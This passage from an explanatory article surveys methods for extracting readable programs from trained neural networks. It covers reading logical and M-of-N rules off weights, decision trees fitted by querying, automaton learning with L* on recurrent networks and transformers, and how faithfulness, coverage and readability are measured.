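# Extracting readable programs from trained neural networks

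## What does it mean to extract a program from a trained network?

Program extraction, or decompilation, means producing a readable program that does what a trained neural network does. The network itself is a long list of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted until the network did its task well, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how it does the task. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) dates the subject to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant published a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a survey by Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), covers 132 methods.

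People want such programs for different reasons. An engineer may be looking for the kinds of input a network gets wrong or, as Ciatto and colleagues point out, the kinds it gets right through an unethical decision process. Anyone who uses a network to drive a car or manage a power grid, two examples from Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), would like some guarantee about its behaviour. A scientist may suspect that the network has picked up a regularity in the data that nobody has written down yet. In AI safety, researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse engineer networks from their internals. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom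 was that this was impossible.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron is a small formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with one more number, the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. With inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, bias $b$ and activation function $\sigma$, the output is

$$y = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b).$$

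The simplest activation function is a step function, which outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Modern networks more often use ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

If a step neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1, its bias determines what it computes.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total with bias −1.5 | Output | Total with bias −0.5 | Output |
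|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With bias −1.5 the neuron computes AND, and with bias −0.5 it computes OR. Any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives AND, and any bias above −1 and up to 0 gives OR, so a reader can drop the decimals without changing what the neuron computes.

That stops being true when the activation function is smooth. If the four totals of the AND neuron go through the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the outputs are roughly 0.18, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.62. These match AND only after rounding at one half, and whether the rounding does any harm depends on how later neurons use the difference between 0.18 and 0.38. According to Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *Opening the AI black box*, the greatest difference between a network and a program is that a network is "fuzzy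 and continuous" while a program is "precise and discrete". Replacing continuous values with a finite set of symbols, as this rounding does, is called discretisation.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Suppose the outputs of the OR neuron and the AND neuron go into a third step neuron with weights 1 and −1 and bias −0.5. The third neuron then outputs 1 exactly when one of the original inputs is 1 and the other is 0. This function is exclusive or (XOR), which no single step neuron can compute. The numbers that pass between layers while the network processes an input are called its activations, or hidden state. Unlike the weights, they change with the input.

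Training sets the weights and biases. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Usually the only goal is a smaller error, so nothing in the procedure favors weights that a person could read.

### A compiled program with no source

Programmers have a similar problem with ordinary software. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, which are often all that anyone outside the company gets. A decompiler translates the instructions back into something like the source. *Decaf* (2026) reports that the output of traditional decompilers is significantly harder to understand than the code the programmer wrote, and *Faultless* (2026) attributes this partly to information lost in compilation.

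Chris Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to a compiled program part by part. The weights and biases correspond to the compiled binary, and the architecture, or how the layers connect, corresponds to the processor that runs it. Activations correspond to memory, and a single neuron or a direction in activation space corresponds to a variable.

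The comparison shows how understanding a network could be possible. Reverse engineers do not try a program on every input, since the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. They can read the code, which is a much shorter description of the same behaviour. Olah argues that the weights are also such a description, if somebody can make sense of them. But a line such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. A weight is similarly meaningless on its own, because it only describes how one activation affects another. A later talk by Olah (2023), *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives an example from an image-recognition network. One neuron responds to cars, and its incoming weights are a small grid of numbers with no obvious meaning. Once we know that the inputs are a window detector and a wheel detector,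 we can read the grid as a definition of a car, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

A compiled binary comes from source code that a person wrote, so a decompiler has something to recover. The comparison fails for a trained network because, as Olah puts it, "there was never anything like source code in the middle", and training goes straight from the goal to the weights. Dávila Quintero, in *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs*, instead counts the training data and the learning process as the source. That reading is coherent, but recovering this kind of source would produce a set of examples without explaining what the network does with them.

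Whether a network contains a program to recover seems to depend on the network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied networks that do have something like source code. They had the language model GPT-6 Astra directly write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Two language models then each translated the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had left about 96% of the weights at zero, whereas a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all of them. Astra also wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a tidy list of rules. These were right about half the time, against 97% for a trained network, though one model's failure to write a program for digits doesn't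 prove that none exists.

Researchers have extracted readable programs from some trained networks but not others. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They often extracted short, readable programs from transformers that gave correct answers on inputs longer than any in training, but their method failed on transformers that did not. Even when a network contains a readable program, the program's variables may not correspond to individual neurons, because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition).

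### Rules, automata, formulas and code

Using symbols is not enough to make an output readable, because the numbers in an array of weights are symbols too. Ciatto and colleagues use a definition with three parts: there is a set of symbols, a grammar combines them in possibly infinite ways, and every symbol and every combination has a meaning. Arrays of weights usually fail on the grammar, because their size is fixed in advance, and on the meaning, because a single entry means little apart from its neighbours.

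The oldest kind of output that passes is the if-then rule. Wurm writes a rule for a network $N$ as $\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$, which means that whenever the input $x$ satisfies $\varphi$, the output $N(x)$ satisfies $\psi$. An example is "If the income is above 30,000 and there are no missed payments, the output is *approve*."

For functions of bits there is a standard shape for the condition. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, and the small XOR network above comes out as

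```
(x1 AND NOT x2)
OR (NOT x1 AND x2)
```

Michaud and colleagues note that such a formula always exists. One can be built by writing an AND for each combination of inputs on which the output is 1, then joining the ANDs with OR. The result, a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), can be too long to read. For example, a DNF for "an odd number of these 20 bits are 1" needs 524,288 ANDs.

A finite state machine, or automaton, does that job in two lines. It has finitely many states, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol read:

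```
in state EVEN:  read 0, stay in EVEN;  read 1, go to ODD
in state ODD:   read 0, stay in ODD;   read 1, go to EVEN
```

Automata are a natural extraction target for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from step to step.

When the values are numbers and not bits, the usual tool is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces given input and output values:

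```
given:  x = 1, 2, 3, 4    y = 2, 5, 10, 17
found:  y = x*x + 1
```

Code is the most general output and can contain all of these. Some methods produce Python, while Huang and colleagues use a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

### Faithfulness, coverage and readability

Faithfulness is the degree to which the program behaves like the network on a stated set of inputs. Much of the literature says "fidelity", and Zhou defines it for a test set $X$, with $f_R$ for the extracted rules and $f_N$ for the network, as

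$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}.$$

Accuracy has the same formula with the correct answer $h(x)$ in place of $f_N(x)$. Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong. If a network takes a certain handwritten 7 for a 1, a program that also answers 1 gains in fidelity and loses in accuracy. Zhou argued that researchers had mixed up two goals. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier, and trained the network only to get one, doesn't need fidelity. Someone who wants to know how the network works needs fidelity rather than accuracy, and should worry if the rules do better than the network, because then they describe something else. Dávila Quintero's project also puts accuracy first, since he wants logic that is correct about the world whatever the network outputs.

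Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness as match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the network was trained to predict. A program passes if its match accuracy is at least 90%, so it can still differ from the network on one input in ten.

Any such score depends on coverage, meaning which inputs are tested. A "program" that always answers 0 agrees with the AND neuron on three of the four possible inputs, but if only one in a thousand test cases is (1, 1), the same useless program scores 99.9%. Wurm's ideal set of rules must be correct and must determine the output for every input. Testing can rarely check every input, since even a 10 × 10 grid of zeros and ones has about $10^{30}$ patterns. Theorem provers can cover them all with a proof, but Wurm shows that checking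 a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, and no known method for such problems is fast in the worst case.

The Breakout networks show how much the choice of inputs can matter. Astra's network has weights of 200 to 1,000 on the neurons that decide the move, so those neurons are always fully on or fully off, and the extracted programs match the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a network whose corresponding weights are 3 and −3. Goworek and colleagues found that exact rules for that network exist only for boards that can occur in a game.

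Readability is harder to measure. Researchers in Zhou's field counted the rules and the conditions in each rule. These counts help, but a short program is still hard to understand if its variables have names like `h17`. The names have to stand for something, such as the column where the ball will land.

It is easy to do perfectly on some of these tests by giving up on another. The AND neuron written out as code is

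```
y = 1 if 1.0*x1 + 1.0*x2 - 1.5 > 0 else 0
```

which is exactly faithful on every input and, at this size, readable. Do the same to a trained network of the size of Astra's, which has 20,486 weights, and the result is still exactly faithful on every input. It is also a page of arithmetic with some twenty thousand constants in it, and the reader is back where they started. Huang and colleagues ran into a sophisticated version of this. They prove that a transformer of a certain type, given a simplifying assumption about one of its operations, has an exact translation into their version of RASP. The translated program is exponentially large in the depth of the network, so most of their work goes into cutting it down while watching the match accuracy. A lookup table of all the tested inputs fails in another way, with a perfect score on the test and no answer for anything else.

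### Reading, querying, or training for readability

One way to extract a program is to read the network's weights or activations. The literature calls such methods decompositional, because in their classic form they extract a rule from each neuron and then combine the rules. For the AND neuron, this means working out from the weights 1 and 1 and the bias −1.5 that the total is above zero only when both inputs are 1. Reading the weights can in principle reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But the method has to suit the architecture, and somebody has to work out what the intermediate values mean.

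Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs, and fit rules to the record, without looking inside the network. Four queries cover every possible input to the AND neuron. Thirty binary inputs would take about a billion queries, so in practice these methods sample the inputs and miss any behavior the sample doesn't show. They work on any network, including one whose weights are secret. Many methods combine the two approaches.

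Another approach is to build networks that are easy to read. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) bases its networks on a logic in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A network translates exactly into a logical formula if every neuron meets a certain condition; otherwise, the method gives an approximate formula and measures its error. *Weights to Code* (2026) similarly uses a "Discrete Transformer", designed so that human-readable programs can be extracted from it. This approach avoids much of the difficulty, but it doesn't help with existing networks, and a network built to be readable may perform worse at its task than one trained without that constraint.

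## How are logical rules read off a neuron's weights?

The AND neuron is easy to read because it has only two inputs and their weights are equal. Suppose a step neuron has four inputs, each either true (1) or false (0), with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1. It has a threshold of 4 instead of a bias, so it outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 4. A false input adds nothing to the sum, so we can work out what the neuron computes by finding the sets of inputs whose weights add up to 4 or more.

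Nine sets do, but five of them contain a smaller set that is already enough, so a reader can ignore those five. The minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and each becomes an AND:

```
(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3)
OR (x1 AND x4) OR (x2 AND x3)
```

This formula gives the same output as the neuron on all 16 inputs. If the last weight is lowered from 1 to 0.9, inputs 1 and 4 together reach only 3.9, which is below the threshold, and none of the other minimal sets includes input 4. The rule becomes "at least two of the first three". The fourth input no longer matters, so lowering its weight further, even to 0, doesn't change the rule. Most of the digits in a weight don't matter, but finding the ones that do requires checking every sum that includes the weight.

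### Searching for the minimal sets

The simplest search checks each input alone, then each pair, and so on, and discards any set that contains a smaller set whose weights reach the threshold. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) describes a better search, which goes through the weights from largest to smallest. It adds inputs until their sum reaches the threshold, records the set, then backs up and tries the next possibility. Every recorded set is minimal, because the last input added has the smallest weight and the set fell short without it, so removing any other input would also leave the set short. For the weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, this search tests 10 of the 15 non-empty sets.

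Negative weights need one extra step. For example, if an input x has weight −2, we can rewrite −2x as 2(1 − x) − 2. This lets us replace x with NOT x, change the weight to 2, and raise the threshold by 2. The search then runs as before.

The number of sets to search doubles with every input. The network in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) had 228 inputs, which have about $4 \times 10^{68}$ subsets. Early implementations therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano (1988) limited the number of conditions in a rule, while Towell and Shavlik's version, SUBSET, limits the number of rules it looks for at each neuron. With either limit, the extracted rules are no longer guaranteed to match the neuron.

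In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler settled, for logic programs, whether the answer from a completed search is the only one. A logic program is a list of clauses that each give a condition for some output to be true. They call a program reduced if no clause contradicts itself, repeats a condition, or is redundant because another clause for the same output needs only some of its conditions. They prove that if no clause uses negation, exactly one reduced program has a given behaviour, and it is also the smallest.

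To prove this, suppose two reduced programs behave identically, but the first has a clause that the second lacks. If we make that clause's conditions true and everything else false, the second program must produce the same output, so it has a clause that needs only some of those conditions. By the same argument, the first program has a clause that needs no conditions beyond those of this shorter one. That makes the original clause redundant, which contradicts the assumption that the first program was reduced.

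So the four ANDs above are the only reduced answer for that neuron. The same holds for a single neuron with negative weights, once NOT x has replaced x. It can fail for a whole network, because an input can help in one situation and hurt in another. Lehmann and colleagues give an example that amounts to these two formulas:

```
(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (a AND c) OR (NOT a AND b)
(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)
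```

The programs give the same output on all eight inputs, and no equivalent program is shorter, so two people could extract different programs from the same network and both be right.

Lehmann and colleagues get their starting program by running the network on every possible input, so they can only handle small networks. In a toy problem about the Loch Ness monster, they reduced the program from 72 clauses to the 5 that had generated the training data. Their result was worse on Monks 2, a standard test problem. The correct rule is "exactly two of the six attributes have the value 1", but the extracted program has 104 clauses. They attribute this mainly to their encoding of the attributes, but another reason is that logic programs of this kind cannot count.

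### Rules that count

An M-of-N rule is true if at least M of N listed conditions hold. AND is the case where M equals N, and OR is the case where M is 1. In between, the saving can be huge. A majority vote over 21 inputs is a single line, "at least 11 of these 21". In DNF it needs an AND for every set of 11 inputs, which makes

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

ANDs with 11 conditions each, and by Lehmann and colleagues' theorem there is no shorter DNF.

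But M-of-N rules require the inputs to be interchangeable, and unequal weights usually prevent this. In the neuron with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, inputs 1 and 4 together activate the neuron but inputs 2 and 4 do not, so no single M-of-N rule fits. A step neuron with five binary inputs can compute 94,572 different functions, but only 812 of them can be written as a single M-of-N rule, even if inputs may be negated.

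Towell and Shavlik's solution was to make the weights equal. Their method, MofN, first groups the incoming weights of each neuron into clusters of similar values and replaces every weight by the average of its cluster. It then drops clusters that cannot affect the output, or that never matter on the training examples. Next it retrains the biases, with the weights frozen, to repair some of the damage. Only then does it write out the rules. In one of their examples, a neuron has four weights averaging 1.1 and three averaging 6.1. The four small ones can never tip the balance, which leaves "two of these three". Two clusters can also survive, as in

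```
A if 5.1 * (number true of B, C, D, E)
   + 3.5 * (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10
```

The method rewrites this as three rules: two of the first group, or one of the first group and two of the second, or all three of the second. If this would take more than five rules, the method leaves the numbers in.

They tested this on two problems in molecular biology. The first is recognising promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a gene's expression begins, and the second is finding splice junctions, the borders of the stretches that the cell cuts out. Agreement here is fidelity, the share of training examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer.

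| Problem | SUBSET: number of rules | SUBSET: agreement | MofN: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 322 | 87% | 99% |
| Splice junctions | 364 | 86% | 93% |

The MofN rule sets were also much smaller, with fewer rules (before the final rewriting) than the sets biologists had written by hand. But the 99% agreement mostly reflects examples that both the network and the rules got right. On the examples the network got wrong, the MofN rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so anyone reading the rules to find the network's mistakes would have missed most of them.

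These networks were also unusually easy to read because Towell and Shavlik had built them from the biologists' rules before training. Each hidden neuron started with a name and a meaning, and training mostly preserved the meanings. They describe reading rules from an arbitrary network as extremely difficult.

### Chaining rules through layers

To get a rule for a whole network, we extract a rule for every neuron, then substitute each neuron's rule wherever its output appears in another neuron's rule. For the small XOR network, this gives `(x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)`, which is exactly XOR.

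A rule read off step neurons is exact because they output only 0 or 1. Rules for smooth neurons can be wrong. Suppose three hidden neurons have smooth activation functions, and the next neuron gives each of them weight 2 and has a threshold of 2. Its rule is "at least one of the three is on". If all three have an activation of 0.4, they all count as off and the rule predicts 0, but the weighted sum is 2.4 and the neuron turns on. If one is at 0.6 and the others are at 0, the rule predicts 1, but the sum is only 1.2. Towell and Shavlik made the activation functions steeper to reduce this problem. Short rules can also be wrong because they leave out many small weights, which can have a significant combined effect.

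*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) points out that errors in one layer pass to the next and compound. If a neuron takes input from ten hidden neurons, and the rule for each is wrong 2% of the time, independently, then at least one of the ten rules is wrong about 18% of the time. Not every such error changes the output, but errors can accumulate over the many layers of a deep network.

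Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked how well rules can do on each layer by itself. They gave every rule the network's true activations as input, so that no errors carried over from below. For each neuron they chose a cut-off that separates on from off, and they did the same for each of its inputs. They then sorted the inputs by the size of their weights and tried every M-of-N rule on the top N. This takes roughly $n^2$ trials for $n$ inputs instead of $2^n$, although it can miss the best rule if the inputs are correlated. The winner is the rule $R$ with the lowest value of

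$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R),$$

where $E$ is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, $C$ is the rule's complexity, and $\beta$ sets the price of complexity.

The complexity score is the length of the equivalent DNF, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. This is a strange choice for M-of-N rules, because the majority vote over 21 inputs gets the worst possible score, 1, although it is easy to understand.

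One neuron from a network that classifies pictures of clothes shows the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. With no penalty on complexity, the best rule is 5-of-13. A mild penalty gives 3-of-4, which makes about 1.7 times as many errors, and a heavy one gives a single condition, which makes about five times as many. For the final layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ cut complexity from 0.7 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. However, a rule for one of ten digits can be about 90% accurate even if it always outputs no.

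Hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. In the digit networks, the layer just before the last was the hardest, and making the rules more complex never eliminated the errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many inputs each have too little effect to include in a rule but have a significant effect together. Even the final layer isn't always readable. When they trained the lower layers as an autoencoder, to reproduce the input rather than name the digit, they found no accurate rules of any complexity for the final layer. Their search covers only one family of rules, so a readable description of another kind could still exist. But this family most resembles a neuron, and I expect plain ANDs and ORs to do worse.

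*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a more recent method that tries to make rule extraction workable for large trained networks by requiring less of the rules. For each class, it first finds neurons that activate on nearly all inputs of the class, for example at least 95% of them. It then picks the neurons in the preceding layer that contribute most to these, measured by the average of weight times activation. A threshold turns each chosen neuron into a true-or-false condition. The rules that combine these conditions come from data, so the weights only help to choose the neurons.

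The last step is to find out what the conditions mean. For ResNet, a large image-recognition network, NeuroLogic searches for parts of an image whose removal makes a condition false, and a person names those parts. Under one resulting rule, ResNet classifies an image as a dog if it contains a nose, legs and ears. Cats have these parts too, so the conditions inside the network must be more specific than the names. The rule shows which parts of the image matter, but not how ResNet recognises a nose.

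### Designing a layer for the search

The alternative is to train a layer that the subset search can handle. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) does this with a layer called TELL, which allows no negative weights. Turning on another input can then never turn the output off, so the search can stop adding inputs to a set once it reaches the threshold. To allow for negation, the layer takes each input twice, as $x$ and as $1 - x$. If the inputs are 0 or 1, and the output counts as on when it is above one half, the minimal sets give a DNF that matches each output exactly. This is a theorem, and extracting the rules requires no retraining or averaging.

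Each weight is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a positive scale. Training penalises open gates, which pushes the layer towards using few inputs. The method then deletes the smallest weights and continues training. Without the gates, accuracy at telling 200 species of birds apart fell from 92.39% to 0.51%.

TELL learns a cut-off for each non-binary input. In a test with the hidden rule `(x1 > 0.5 AND x2 > 0.2) OR (x1 > 0.5 AND x3 > 0.7)`, the best of 15 runs recovered the rule almost perfectly, with 0.48 in place of 0.5. The four competing networks that derive their rules from a truth table after training all found only `x1 > 0.5`. The table below compares TELL with those four on real data. Fidelity here is an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false activations of the rules.

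| Task | TELL accuracy | TELL fidelity | Fidelity of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of intensive-care patients | 79.28% | 96.15% | 58.38–91.15% |
| Principles of democracy by country | 92.50% | 97.56% | 60.30–97.49% |
| Even or odd handwritten digit | 99.85% | 99.98% | 41.03–99.90% |
| Species of bird | 92.39% | 97.99% | 75.35–97.56% |

The best competitor comes close to TELL on three of the four tasks, though which competitor is best varies by task. Ragno and colleagues attribute TELL's missing few percent to how it handles multiple classes. Each output has its own rule, and nothing forces exactly one rule to be true. They report measuring 100% fidelity on every dataset when each output is evaluated separately. The theorem does not guarantee this result for non-binary inputs, because a learned cut-off still lets through values between 0 and 1.

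TELL seems to lose little accuracy. On top of an existing bird-recognition network with 768 features, it reached 82.26%, against 84.78% for the network's original final layer, and extracting the rules took about a minute. In the image tasks, however, TELL replaces only the end of the network. The rest still has to turn the picture into features such as wing colour, and nobody has extracted a program from that part.

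The search also remains exponential in the worst case. TELL writes its rules in DNF, so if a trained neuron weighted 21 inputs equally and fired only when at least 11 were on, TELL would have to list a separate AND for each of the 352,716 combinations of 11 inputs. It relies on the penalty and the pruning to avoid such solutions, even when a majority vote is the right answer.

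## What can be recovered by querying a network without opening it?

The subset search and TELL both work on weights, so they cannot handle parts of a network with too many weights or weights that are too tangled. Pedagogical methods avoid this problem by using only the network's outputs. Researchers call a network used this way an oracle. The hard part is choosing which inputs to give it.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced TREPAN, which fits a decision tree to a network's outputs. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or a final output. Programs that learn trees from data soon run short of examples because each question divides them among its branches. Five yes-or-no questions would split the 435 examples in one of the paper's data sets into groups averaging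 about 14.

TREPAN makes more examples as it needs them. To choose a question, it generates random inputs that fit all the earlier answers on that branch and runs the network on them, until it has at least 1,000 examples to judge by. The questions can be M-of-N conditions. At each step it extends the branch with the largest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that end up there. It closes a branch once it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same output, and in these experiments it stopped at 15 questions. The table compares its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the data alone.

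| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees are also small. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average and C4.5 needed 155. But the tree extracted from the promoter network still fails to reproduce many of the network's mistakes. The network is wrong on 9.4% of test examples, and the accuracy and fidelity figures together imply that the tree repeats only about 40% of those errors. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately, so some of its queries combine values that never occur together in real data.

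### Learning an automaton with L*

A tree of this kind needs a fixed list of features, so an automaton is the more natural target for strings of any length. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how to learn an automaton exactly from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language, the set of strings to accept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it accepts exactly that language. If not, the reply includes a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the language differ.

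Angluin's L* algorithm records the answers to its queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a string read so far, each column stands for a possible continuation, and each entry records whether the string followed by the continuation belongs to the language. If two strings have different rows, some continuation produces a member of the language when added to one but not the other, so the two strings must lead to different states.

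One example is the language of binary strings with an even number of 1s. The algorithm starts with the empty string as its only state and its only continuation. The empty string contains no 1s, so it belongs to the language. The algorithm then tries each symbol. The string `0` belongs, so its row matches the empty string's. The string `1` doesn't belong, and its row matches no existing state. The table is therefore not yet "closed", and the algorithm adds `1` as a second state. It then extends `1` to `10` and `11`, whose rows match existing states.

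| String so far | Belongs? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | EVEN (new) |
| `0` | yes | EVEN |
| `1` | no | ODD (new) |
| `10` | no | ODD |
| `11` | yes | EVEN |

The table is now closed and gives the two-line EVEN/ODD automaton shown earlier. The equivalence query returns "yes" after five membership queries.

This language is so simple that the algorithm never meets a counterexample. If the rule is instead "the number of 1s is a multiple of three", the strings `1`, `10` and `11` all get the answer "no". The algorithm therefore treats `1` and `11` as the same state and proposes an automaton that accepts only strings without any 1s. One counterexample is `111`, which is in the language but which this automaton rejects. `1` and `11` should be separate states, because adding another 1 gives `11` (no) in one case and `111` (yes) in the other. Given this counterexample, the algorithm makes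 `11` a state, adds the continuation `1` as a column, and arrives at the correct three states.

The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* shows that if the smallest correct automaton has $m$ states, L* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows roughly with $m^2$ and logarithmically with the length of the longest counterexample.

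With a trained network as the oracle, membership queries are easy, since each takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are hard, because strings can be of any length and nobody can try them all. But membership queries alone are not enough because, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many regular languages (those that some finite automaton recognises) fit any finite set of membership answers.

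### Standing in for the equivalence query

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) gives a workable substitute for the equivalence query, though it requires looking inside the network. The method divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. It then explores this automaton and the one built by L* side by side, starting with short strings. If the network's output on some string differs from the L* automaton's, that string is a counterexample.

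Another kind of conflict arises when two strings land in the same region but in different states of the L* automaton. The method then picks a continuation that separates those two states, appends it to both strings, and runs the network on the results. This either produces a counterexample or shows that the region was too coarse, in which case the method splits it. Every counterexample is genuine because the method checks it against the network's output. But even when the two automata agree, the network may still differ from both.

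The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages such as "no three 0s in a row". It also recovered the exact target for 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An older method, which cuts every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, often produced over 60,000 states on such networks and hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

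The counterexamples were also useful for finding errors in the networks themselves. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise balanced brackets, and it was right on all of its roughly 44,600 training strings. Extraction found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction found that this network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in either network in 400 seconds.

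But the method never produced a usable program for the email network. Its last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. L* has no tolerance for noise, so every irregularity in a badly trained network adds states to the automaton.

### Extraction from transformers

A transformer doesn't carry a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious what to divide into regions. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted an automaton from that network. For eight of the 11 languages the transformers had learned, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string, and for the other three it agreed on at least 95%.

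The automata were large where the transformer had failed to learn. For binary numbers divisible by three, the automaton had about 30 states, although three are enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences. I don't think the size is good evidence of that, because the imitation agreed with this transformer on only 65% of the strings. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that in any case such an automaton describes the imitation rather than the transformer. They apply Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer, using its activations just before the output as its state.

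The transformers had one layer and were trained on strings of 32 symbols. Across seven languages, extraction returned exactly the intended machine in 19 of 21 runs. The transformers had not learned one of these languages, "an odd number of 1s", which needs the same two states as the worked example, with the answers swapped. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of 100-symbol strings they were right 46% of the time. Yet in two of three runs the method returned the perfect two-state machine, in about a quarter of a second or less, because the equivalence check starts with short strings, on which the transformer makes no mistakes. Anyone who read the program would wrongly conclude that the network can tell whether the number of 1s is odd in a string of any length.

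Extraction can also explain why a network fails. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings of the language "all 1s". The extracted machines agreed with the transformers perfectly, but lacked the rejecting state that a 0 should lead to, because the transformers had never seen a 0.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, leave the network closed and replace the equivalence query with random tests. For the $i$-th query they draw

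$$n_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

inputs. A candidate that disagrees with the network on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs passes all $n_i$ tests with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^{n_i} \le \delta/2^i$. Added up over all the queries, this comes to at most $\delta$. With both parameters at 1%, the first query takes 530 inputs and the tenth takes 1,154, which is cheap.

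The guarantee covers only the distribution that the inputs are drawn from. If the inputs are random strings of 30 brackets, just 0.9% are balanced, so a program that always outputs 0 could also pass.

The extracted program also depends on what the method assumes about inputs it never tries. Da Silva and Yovine extract grammars, which, unlike finite automata, can describe brackets nested to any depth. The algorithm they build on assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced string. Under this assumption, the automaton extracted from one transformer trained on brackets had two states. When they also queried the transformer on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states.

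For language models, the form of the query can change the result. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) extracted probabilistic automata from GPT-2 to compare the professions it predicts after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in". The probabilities varied considerably with a setting that determines whether "medicine" is encoded as one token or three.

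### Copying an agent's decisions

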